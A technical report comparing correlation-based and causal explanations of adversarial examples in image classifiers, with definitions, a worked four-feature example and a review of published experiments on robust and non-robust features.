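# Causal and correlation-based explanations of adversarial examples: do they predict different things?

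## The two explanations and what would tell them apart

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "cow" or "stop sign". A network that labels a photograph correctly will often return a different label after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. This is a security problem for face recognition and for vision in autonomous cars, and it is also a scientific puzzle because the same networks do very well on ordinary test images.

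People often confuse two explanations of adversarial examples because they sound alike. The correlation-based explanation is that classifiers use patterns that really predict the label but that a small change can flip. The causal explanation is that classifiers use patterns that merely accompany the label, such as the background against which an object usually appears. *Natural Jammers* (2026), a study of unmodified photographs on which fragile patterns mislead classifiers, describes a prevailing view that such patterns are "spurious shortcuts", which combines the two explanations. The two explanations suggest different remedies. The obvious remedy for fragile patterns is to train on perturbed images. For patterns that merely accompany the label, it is to break the link between objects and their surroundings, though whether this would help against small perturbations at all is an open question.

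### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

A classifier computes a score for each possible class and returns the class with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as a second image z that the classifier assigns to a different class and whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The distance comes from a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. On CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each pixel value may change by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

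The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, y the correct label, S the set of allowed perturbations and L the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation of each image, and in the outer minimization, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low despite these perturbations. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner maximization. This attack computes which small pixel changes would raise the loss, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into the allowed set if it has left it, and repeats.

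Researchers also use PGD to measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, but the result can be too high. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the loss can round to zero, and PGD stalls even though adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where rescaling the network's scores made PGD effective again. They built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks (two improved versions of PGD and two of a different design) that needs no tuning for each new defence, and ran it on over 50 published models. Nearly all had lower robust accuracy than reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. Robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is therefore an upper bound, and is sometimes well above the true value.

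The problem remains unsolved under these measures. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. It classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

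### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The correlation-based explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. They argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they are good at picking up every pattern that helps predict the label. Earlier work had tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations arising from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or from accidents of a finite training set.

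They define their terms for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a real number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data distribution, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as informative.

- A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ. On average the feature has the same sign as the label.
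- A ρ-useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ > 0, if E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ. Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations of x, and "inf" is the lowest value to which the attacker can push the product. The attacker picks a separate δ for every image, knowing its label.
- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero and is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

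To illustrate the definitions, suppose f is a weighted sum of pixel values and the attacker may change each value by up to ε. Ignoring the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the most damaging attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers y·f(x), which reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Let ρ be 0.4 and ε be 8/255, about 0.031. If the absolute weights add up to 5, the attacker can remove 0.16, leaving a correlation of about 0.24 with the label. If they add up to 20, the attacker can remove 0.63, and the correlation drops to about −0.23. The second feature, which typically adds up faint differences across many pixels, is as informative as the first on clean images. It would also count as robust if the budget were below 0.02, so whether a feature is robust also depends on the budget and the norm.

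Ordinary training cannot distinguish between these two features. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and returns the sign. The simplest loss for such a classifier is the negative of the average product of the label and this sum. Each feature affects that loss only through its weight times E[y·f(x)], so the two features in the example, both with ρ = 0.4, lower the loss by the same amount per unit of weight. This loss does not depend on γ, but the adversarial loss does. If a classifier relied on the fragile feature alone, its adversarial loss would rise as that feature's weight increased. On this view, adversarial training works by penalizing reliance on fragile features.

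Ilyas and colleagues supported the framework with experiments. In one, networks trained on images with apparently wrong labels still classified ordinary test images well. The researchers acknowledged that their definitions would unintentionally count a combination of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one as a useful non-robust feature, although they argue that their experiments rule this out. They also do not exclude other sources of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) addresses that gap and uses the name "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that do not directly exploit non-robust features. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a rival theory that attributes the whole phenomenon to the high dimensionality of "machine perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of inputs that a network treats as the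 same thing. The correlation-based explanation is therefore best read as a claim that useful non-robust features exist and that attackers exploit them. It does not imply that these features account for every case.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the two-class definitions of Ilyas and colleagues to many classes and finds useful non-robust features throughout medical image collections. In the extended definition, a feature of one class is non-robust if the perturbation makes it correlate with another class. This follows the two-class case, where a feature whose correlation with the correct label turns negative becomes correlated with the other label.

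No version of the definitions depends on why a feature correlates with the label. The outline of a cow, the grass under it and the camera's noise pattern all qualify by the same criteria, but the causal explanation starts from the differences between them.

### Causal graphs, content and style

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network is trained to distinguish cows from camels. In the training pictures, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well on such pictures but fails on easy photographs of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

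A causal graph represents variables as points and draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the animal pictures, the animal's shape and the landscape both have arrows to the image because both affect the pixels. The shape also has an arrow to the label, because the person labeling the picture looks at the animal. The landscape has no arrow to the label but still correlates with it. One plausible reason is that pictures taken on farmland tend to show cows and grass, while those taken in the desert tend to show camels and sand. Place is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other.

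An intervention, written do(·), sets a variable by outside action and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) use umbrellas as an example. Seeing open umbrellas suggests that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain. In the pictures, do(landscape = beach) would put every animal on sand. The cows and their labels would stay the same, but green would no longer be associated with "cow". Schölkopf and colleagues call an intervention hard if it fixes a variable at one value, as this one does, and soft if it only changes how the variable depends on its causes, as sending some of the photographers to the coast would.

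In this vocabulary, content covers the causes of an image that determine its label, here the animal's shape. Style covers the other causes, here landscape, lighting, colour and texture. What counts as content or style depends partly on the researcher's choices. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images (cropped, flipped, recoloured), and defines content as whatever the alterations leave unchanged. A researcher who recolours images therefore makes colour part of style. The paper also allows content to influence style, as when an animal's species affects the landscape it appears in. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the two are independent.

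The causal thesis about adversarial examples is that models are vulnerable because they rely on associations between style and the label. Zhang and colleagues call these associations the origin of the vulnerability. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) names background, colour and camera angle as likely sources. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) attributes non-robust features themselves to confounding, which would make the correlation-based explanation part of the causal one. More recently, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that features which cause the target stay predictive under interventions, while shortcuts fail. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) adds the qualification that visual context can be a helpful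 clue as well as a confounder.

The causal explanation has a gap, because a perturbation of 8/255 cannot turn a pasture into a beach. Zhang and colleagues accept that drastic changes of style hardly ever occur within such budgets, and they reply that the attacker exploits the association between style and label without replacing the style. For that to work, a tiny change in the pixels must be able to trigger the network's response to the style. Some patterns of style surely meet this condition, but such fragility is also what defines a non-robust feature. If the causal explanation has to assume fragility, its predictions may come from the correlation-based explanation.

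### Why one dataset does not fix a graph

The frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. As Schölkopf and colleagues point out, three causal graphs fit this fact: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, affects both. All three graphs can produce the same observations, so without further assumptions, no amount of data on storks and births can show which is correct. But the graphs make different predictions about whether bringing in more storks would change the birth rate.

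Collections of labelled images have the same ambiguity. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a set of handwritten digits. Someone may have given a writer a list of labels and asked her to write the matching digits, in which case the labels caused the images. The writer may have chosen the digits herself and noted the labels alongside, so that her choice caused both. Or someone may have labelled finished images, in which case the images caused the labels. The dataset can be the same in all three cases.

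Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples should be harder to find in the third story, where a classifier approximates the real mechanism that produced the labels. CIFAR-10 and most other photograph collections fit this story rather well, since people labelled the pictures after they were taken, yet classifiers trained on them are still vulnerable. Schölkopf and colleagues allow for this, noting that an attack may exploit flaws in the classifier's approximation of the mechanism. That is reasonable, but it means their suggestion rules out very little.

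Images add a further difficulty because the variables are hidden. Storks and births come as separate columns in a table, but a photograph comes as pixels, and someone has to decide what the content is before drawing any arrows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that the underlying factors that generated the data generally cannot be recovered from independent samples of a single distribution without further assumptions. In practice, researchers draw the graph from background knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues and *Causal Information Bottleneck* openly acknowledge. This is legitimate, but it means that the images and labels have not confirmed the graph, and good performance by a method inspired by the graph does not confirm it either.

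A causal claim becomes testable when something changes. Researchers can intervene, for example by pasting the cows onto beaches and checking how the classifier labels them. They can also collect data from several environments, meaning sources in which content determines the label as before but the association between style and label may differ. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture and one where 90% do. Comparing the two countries shows that the association is unstable, but the standard practice of pooling the pictures hides this. The makers of MNIST, the best-known digit dataset, shuffled together material from different groups of writers and so discarded the information about what stays stable from writer to writer.

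Arjovsky and colleagues also give a numerical example of what comparing environments can reveal. X₁ causes Y, which equals X₁ plus noise, and Y causes X₂, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Predicting Y from X₁ and X₂ together gives respective coefficients of 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. In the first environment, the average squared error is about 0.9 with both variables and 10 with X₁ alone, so a researcher with only that dataset would have good reason to rely on X₂. A researcher with data from both environments could see that the coefficients change when X₂ is included. If someone intervenes and sets X₂ to a million, the predictor that uses both variables makes a very large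 error, because changing X₂ doesn't affect Y.

It is harder to say how many environments are enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues built on this idea, which looks for a representation of the data whose best classifier is the same in every training environment. It describes a simple setting where the method favors an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020), by contrast, argues that the pictures from the first country would have been enough, because grass appears with only 80% of the cows and so cannot be what makes something a cow. The paper treats each picture as a separate environment and concedes that this is a much stricter notion of invariance. If a few images labelled "cow" contain no cow, the features of cows don't count as invariant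 either. This notion looks too strict for real image collections, where some labels are always wrong.

### A test for the two explanations

Both explanations are claims about what stays the same when something changes, and they share much of their mathematics. Schölkopf and colleagues write the causal goal as finding the predictor with the smallest loss under the worst distribution that a set of interventions can produce. They observe that adversarial training is one way to pursue this goal, with attacks in place of natural interventions. Mądry and colleagues use the same form, a maximum inside a minimum, but their changes are small alterations to the pixels of each image, while the causal explanation considers new associations between style and label.

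A feature can therefore pass one standard and fail the other. The green of a pasture is style, but it is probably a robust feature, because it fills half the picture and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 cannot remove it. Some fine detail along the edge of a hoof might go with cows in every country and still flip under a small perturbation, which would make it content and non-robust. A faint noise pattern from the camera used at one farm would be style and non-robust. The two explanations agree about features of this last kind, and if all the features that matter were like this, the explanations would differ only in vocabulary.

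Judging whether one explanation predicts more than its rival requires a rule fixed before looking at results. An explanation predicts more if it implies an observable outcome that its rival rules out or leaves open, without relying on an assumption added after the result was known. The last condition matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues note that their account is consistent with the finding of Ilyas and colleagues on wrongly labelled images. That may be true, but the finding was already two years old, and being consistent with a known result is much weaker support for an account than having predicted it.

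Applied to a particular case, the rule allows three verdicts.

In some cases, both explanations predict the same outcome, and the causal one only describes it in different terms. One example is the loss of ordinary accuracy under adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues expect this loss in many settings because the training discards features that are useful on clean images. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts* also predicts it, because suppressing shortcuts lowers accuracy wherever the shortcuts still hold. Bunzel finds the loss almost everywhere. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, it averages 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. This result doesn't help us choose between the explanations.

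An explanation gains support when it predicts an outcome that the other does not, and that outcome occurs. Suppose someone trains a classifier on cows and camels in every kind of landscape, so that it stops relying on the pasture. If models are vulnerable because they rely on style, the new classifier should also be harder to fool with small perturbations. The correlation-based explanation gives no reason to expect this, since the pasture was a robust feature and the fragile features are still there. A clear rise in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the rest of the training unchanged, would count in favour of the causal explanation.

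If the same experiment shows no rise, or a fall, the extra prediction is refuted. A defender of the causal explanation could answer that the classifier must have kept some other style feature that nobody measured. That may well be true, but it is an assumption added after the result. The prediction therefore remains refuted until someone identifies the feature, says in advance what removing it will do, and runs the experiment again.

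## A worked example in which the two explanations disagree

The hoof and pasture examples suggest that fragility and causal status are separate properties of a feature. A small example, invented for this report, can make the separation exact. Its numbers were chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Four features

The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the content C equals Y. The style S is also +1 or −1 and agrees with Y 90% of the time. Style has no effect on the label; they agree because of a common cause, such as the photographer's location. If content and style each independently match the location about 94.7% of the time, they match each other 90% of the time.

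The classifier sees neither C nor S. It sees four measurements, each with its own independent, normally distributed noise:

- a = 2C + noise with standard deviation 1
- b = 0.2C + noise with standard deviation 0.1
- c = 2S + noise with standard deviation 1
- d = 0.2S + noise with standard deviation 0.1

Feature b is a one-tenth-scale version of a with the same signal-to-noise ratio, and d is related to c in the same way. An attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.5 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5) but cannot change C, S or Y.

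The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues require features with variance one. Feature a has variance 2² + 1² = 5, so its standard deviation is 2.236. Since C always equals Y, the product Y·a averages 2, and the normalised usefulness is 2/2.236 = 0.894. Feature b has the same usefulness, 0.2/0.2236 = 0.894. For the style features, Y·S averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so their usefulness is 0.8 × 0.894 = 0.716.

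The attacker does the most damage by moving every measurement 0.5 against the label. In normalised units, this shifts a and c by only 0.5/2.236 = 0.224, but it shifts b and d by 2.236, ten times as much. Intervening on style by setting S with a coin flip makes S independent of the place, so Y·S averages zero. This makes c and d useless for prediction, while a and b remain as predictive as before.

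| Feature | Depends on | Usefulness | Value under attack | Usefulness after S is set at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | content | 0.894 | 0.671 | 0.894 |
| b | content | 0.894 | −1.342 | 0.894 |
| c | style | 0.716 | 0.492 | 0 |
| d | style | 0.716 | −1.521 | 0 |

The correlation-based explanation separates features a and c, which survive the attack, from b and d, which do not. The causal explanation separates a and b from c and d. Under both explanations, a is a good feature and d is a bad one, but they disagree about b and c.

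The pattern in the table holds for budgets between 0.2 and 1.6. Below 0.16 all four features are robust, and above 2 none are.

### What each remedy leaves behind

Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the four measurements and returns its sign. The accuracies below follow from the normal distribution.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with S set at random |
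|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ordinary data, using all four features | 99.9% | 11% | 99.6% |
| Best on ordinary data, using a and b only | 99.8% | 14% | 99.8% |
| Best under attack | 98.6% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Feature a alone | 97.7% | 93.3% | 97.7% |

Removing style raises accuracy under attack only from 11% to 14%, because the attacker can still exploit b. The best weights for a and b on ordinary data are 2 and 20, since b has so little noise. With these weights, the total averages 8 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The attacker can subtract 0.5 × (2 + 20) = 11, of which 10 comes through b, so the average total falls to −3, which is in the wrong direction.

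The classifier that does best under attack gives no weight to b and d, and gives c about a quarter of the weight of a. Including c raises accuracy under attack from 93.3% to 94.9%, because c still predicts the label after the attack. But this classifier does worse than one that uses only a when S is set at random, and its ordinary accuracy falls to 93.4% in an environment where style agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

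That loss is modest because a is such a clean signal. The loss from relying on style can be much larger when content is noisy and style is clean. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) used a similar construction, without an attacker, in which a style variable agrees with the label in 90% of cases. The content measurements had a noise variance of 100, and the style measurements had a variance of 1. The largest models did badly where style contradicted the label, and their error on their worst group of examples was about 55%. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%.

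On real images, then, training on varied backgrounds and colours should raise robust accuracy much less than the causal explanation predicts, as long as fragile content features like b remain. Adversarial training should leave a model reliant on robust style features such as the pasture, so the model's accuracy should fall when backgrounds change. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) proves that, in linear regression, adversarial training can even increase this reliance. If models were vulnerable mainly because they relied on style, a successful defence should weaken that reliance.

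Arithmetic alone can't establish either prediction, because the example assumes that features of all four kinds exist. If photographs contained nothing like b, removing style would also remove most of the vulnerability, and the causal explanation would be right in practice. If they contained nothing like c, adversarially trained models would work well on new backgrounds. The experiments can show which of these features real images contain and how heavily networks use them.

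The two remedies are formally similar, which might seem to count against the second prediction. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a small perturbation budget ε, adversarial training roughly minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty of ε times the size of the loss gradient at each image, averaged over images. The practical version of invariant risk minimization also penalises a gradient, but it averages the gradient over a whole environment before measuring its size. If each environment is a single image and the perturbation only scales that image up or down, one penalty is the square of the other, apart from a constant and a bias term.

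Adversarial training resembles invariant learning with each picture as its own environment, and a model cannot learn from a single picture that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Xin and colleagues note that the small perturbations of adversarial training are poorly suited to shifts such as correlation with backgrounds. Their alternative adds the same perturbation to every image from an environment. They tested it on pictures whose backgrounds matched the class in training and were random at test time. It reached 72.6% accuracy, only slightly above the 71.9% for ordinary training.

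### The two-Gaussian theorem

The worked example compares classifiers but doesn't cover how training produces them. Ilyas and colleagues prove a result about training for two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions. The classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the inputs vary within a class. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and classifies an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When Σ is diagonal, the weight on each feature is its mean divided by its variance, which is how the example got the weights 2 and 20.

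In the robust version, an attacker perturbs each input within an ℓ2 budget to make the likelihood as low as possible, and the learner chooses the estimates that do best despite this. The learned mean turns out to be the true one. The learned covariance is

Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that tends to fall as the budget grows. As λ becomes very large the formula returns Σ, the ordinary estimate. For smaller λ it adds variance to every feature, and the addition matters most to features that had little variance to begin with.

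Features a and b have noise variances of 1 and 0.01. With λ = 10, the learned variance is 0.5 + 0.1 + √(0.1 + 0.25), or about 1.19, for a and 0.005 + 0.1 + √(0.001 + 0.000025), or about 0.137, for b. If the means are unchanged, the weight of a would fall by about 16%, from 2 to about 1.68, and the weight of b by about 93%, from 20 to about 1.46. Against the attacker in the worked example, accuracy with a and b alone would rise from 14% to 89%.

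A companion theorem shows that, for a fixed total variance, the extra loss an attacker can cause under the ordinary estimates is smallest when all features have the same variance. On this account, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance, which treats all directions alike, and the learner's, which gives great weight to small changes in directions where the data vary little.

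The assumptions are fairly restrictive. The covariance is diagonal, the attacker uses the ℓ2 norm, and the formula holds only for budgets below some unspecified limit. The proof also replaces the original problem with a relaxed one, in which the attacker applies a single linear rule to all inputs and must stay within the budget only on average. The two problems coincide as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.

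The formula does not depend on whether a feature is causal, and neither do the definitions of useful and robust features. Two features with the same mean and variance within each class receive the same weight, even if one comes from the animal's outline and the other from the landscape. If adversarial training favours content in practice, that will be because content happens to vary on a larger scale than style in the images used.

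### Why robust models drop fragile features

More recent work examines superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference by nudging many overlapping features at once. In their toy network, which compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them, more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

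Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, draws on the correlation-based explanation and proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to represent. To test this, Elimadi took the same toy network and multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 scaled-down features at each of four levels of sparsity (the share of inputs that are zero). At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped none, so the network had room for all 100 features and adversarial training removed the 70.

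The two-Gaussian theorem predicts this outcome for b and d, but the experiment's design makes it almost inevitable. The network minimises squared reconstruction error, so a feature at scale 0.2 contributes 900 times less to the loss than one at scale 6.0, and dropping it barely increases the loss. The attack's length is 10% of the average input's. At the highest sparsity that is roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature can take. The task also has no labels, and "non-robust" here means low amplitude, which Elimadi acknowledges only approximates the original definition. The study covers only a range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently drops more features, uses a one-step ℓ2 attack, and gives an intuitive explanation without a formal proof.

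It is unclear whether larger networks behave this way. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into rarely active features, reconstruct the activations of robust ImageNet models more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate the number of features a layer represents, and found that adversarial training can raise or lower it. The number as much as doubled in two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% in ten-class tasks, though very small networks lost features on every task and wide ones gained them even with ten classes.

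These results refute any general rule that robust networks represent fewer features. They do not refute the correlation-based explanation, since a network could drop its fragile features and add a larger number of robust ones. Bereska and colleagues did not sort the features by fragility, so their counts cannot show whether this happened. None of the three studies separates content from style, so their evidence bears on b and d together.

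### When ignoring style is optimal

The causal explanation does have a clear theoretical success in a different setting, strategic classification, where people change their own features to obtain a favourable decision. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. In the example, income affects repayment, but education is only correlated with it, because an unobserved variable such as socioeconomic status affects both. An applicant whom the bank would reject makes the cheapest change that reverses the decision, if the cost is within a budget.

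Góis and colleagues prove that once the budget is large enough, some classifier that ignores the spurious features makes no errors after people have adapted. It sets a demanding standard, so applicants who fall short raise their income, and at the higher income they actually repay. A classifier that also rewards education encourages people to put effort into changes that don't improve repayment.

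The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden variable together determine the outcome, with no further randomness.
- They do so through a continuous score that never falls when a causal feature moves in its favourable direction.
- A change of bounded size is enough to take anyone whose outcome depends on the hidden variable to a point where the outcome is certainly good.
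- People know the classifier, and an Lp norm (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞) measures the cost of their changes.
- Changing a causal feature changes the true outcome.

In a small example from the same paper, the causal feature is uniform between −1 and 1, the hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is good if the feature plus 0.5U is at least zero. A classifier that accepts everyone whose causal feature is at least zero wrongly rejects people with U = 1 and a feature between −0.5 and 0, who make up one eighth of the population. With a budget of 0.5, they can all raise their feature to zero, which eliminates the error. The theorem guarantees this for budgets of 0.5 or more. Among linear classifiers, the causal one is already the best from a budget of 1/3. But even in this example, a classifier that also uses the spurious feature does better at least for budgets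 from 0.2 up to 1/3.

When the outcome is partly random, the guarantee is weaker. A causal classifier that was optimal on the data from before people adapted has a bounded loss afterwards, while the loss of a classifier that uses all the features has no upper limit. In simulations, the causal classifier performed much better when the spurious feature was easy to change, and slightly worse when the causal feature was easy to change.

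This prediction doesn't follow from the correlation-based definitions, because they don't specify whether changing a feature changes the outcome. But it depends on the last assumption in the list, which adversarial examples violate. The attacker in the four-feature example moves b without changing C, just as a perturbation of a few pixel steps doesn't turn a cow into another animal. If moving b also changed C, as a higher income changes an applicant's ability to repay, the attacked picture of a cow would have become a picture of a camel, and the classifier's new answer would be correct.

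## Training on images whose labels look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues ran experiments to find out whether photographs contain features like b and d. They altered training images so that only certain kinds of feature could help a network predict the labels, then tested the network on ordinary images. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection whose classes they merged into nine, such as dog, bird and insect.

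### How the datasets are made

The robustified set should keep the robust features of the images and lose the others. To build it, the researchers first trained a network adversarially. The layer just before the class scores turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), its activations, and they treated these as the features the network uses. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to solve

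min over x_r of ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

The adjusted image x_r then received the label of x. The starting image was chosen without regard to that label, so a feature that the robust network ignores should not predict the label in the new set. This assumes that the descent does not change such features, which nobody can guarantee.

The researchers then trained new networks on the altered CIFAR-10 images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with activations from an ordinary network instead of from the robust one.

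| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the images are right, so the training method alone does not cause the vulnerability. But the new network loses much of the source network's robustness. The robust accuracies also come from PGD and similar attacks, which can overestimate robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built their own robustified sets and measured a robust accuracy of 18.93% with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.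 With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, one of their networks scored 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. Training on robustified images does make a network more robust, but by less than the original numbers suggest. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

The other two datasets start from an ordinary network. For the random-target set, Ilyas and colleagues drew a target class at random for each image and used PGD to push the image towards that class, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, this budget would change each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. They then stored the perturbed image with the target as its label, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "ship".

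The fixed-target set differs only in how the target is chosen. Each class's target is the next class in the list, and the last class's target is the first. Every cat is labeled "deer", every deer "dog", and every truck "airplane".

New networks trained on these sets never saw the original pairing of images and labels. On the ordinary test set, with its correct labels, they scored as follows:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
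|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% on test images in those proportions. Training on fixed targets doesn't encourage this, since the dogs in that training set are labeled "cat", but the CIFAR-10 column is still clearer evidence.

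### Why the fixed-target result is stronger

The lower score is more informative. With random targets, the visible shape of the animal is almost useless for predicting the label, so a network can ignore it without doing worse in training. When the targets are fixed, the shape predicts the training label very well, but the association is wrong on the test set. A network that learns "cat shape means deer" will do very well in training and then label every ordinary cat a deer.

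The four-feature example from the previous section shows how a network can still succeed, even using only the content features a and b. With two classes, a fixed target is the opposite label, and the attacker moves both features 0.5 towards it. This lowers feature a's average in the direction of the true label from 2 to 1.5, so it still points away from the new label. Feature b's average falls from 0.2 to −0.3, so it now points towards the new label. The best weights on this training set are −1.5 for a and 30 for b. On unperturbed data, feature a pulls the total 3 units in the wrong direction on average and feature b pulls it 6 units in the right one, so the classifier is correct about 81% of the time. Without a useful fragile feature like b, it would nearly always be wrong.

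To measure directly which kind of feature had more influence, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the fixed-target CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat. The network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of the test images and the true label for 43.7%. When they built the fixed-target set by attacking a robust network instead, a network trained on it gave the shifted label for 65.5% and the true label for 5.8%. Small perturbations against a robust network add little that a new network can learn from, so the new network learns from the shapes instead.

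The experiment shows that the fragile features exist, that they predict the true label on new images, and that a network will learn them even when an easier-looking pattern is available. It does not measure how much an ordinary network relies on these features when it trains on ordinary images, because the attack makes the fragile signal stronger than it is in nature. For example, the average of b grew in size from 0.2 to 0.3.

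### Robust feature leakage

Several researchers published comments on the experiment in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a small perturbation also shifts the robust features slightly. With random targets, these features start out uncorrelated with the new label, so even a slight shift creates a correlation that a network can learn. In a random-target set, for example, feature a would average 0.5 in the direction of the new label. A classifier trained on that feature alone would learn the right rule and score 97.7% on unperturbed data without using any fragile features.

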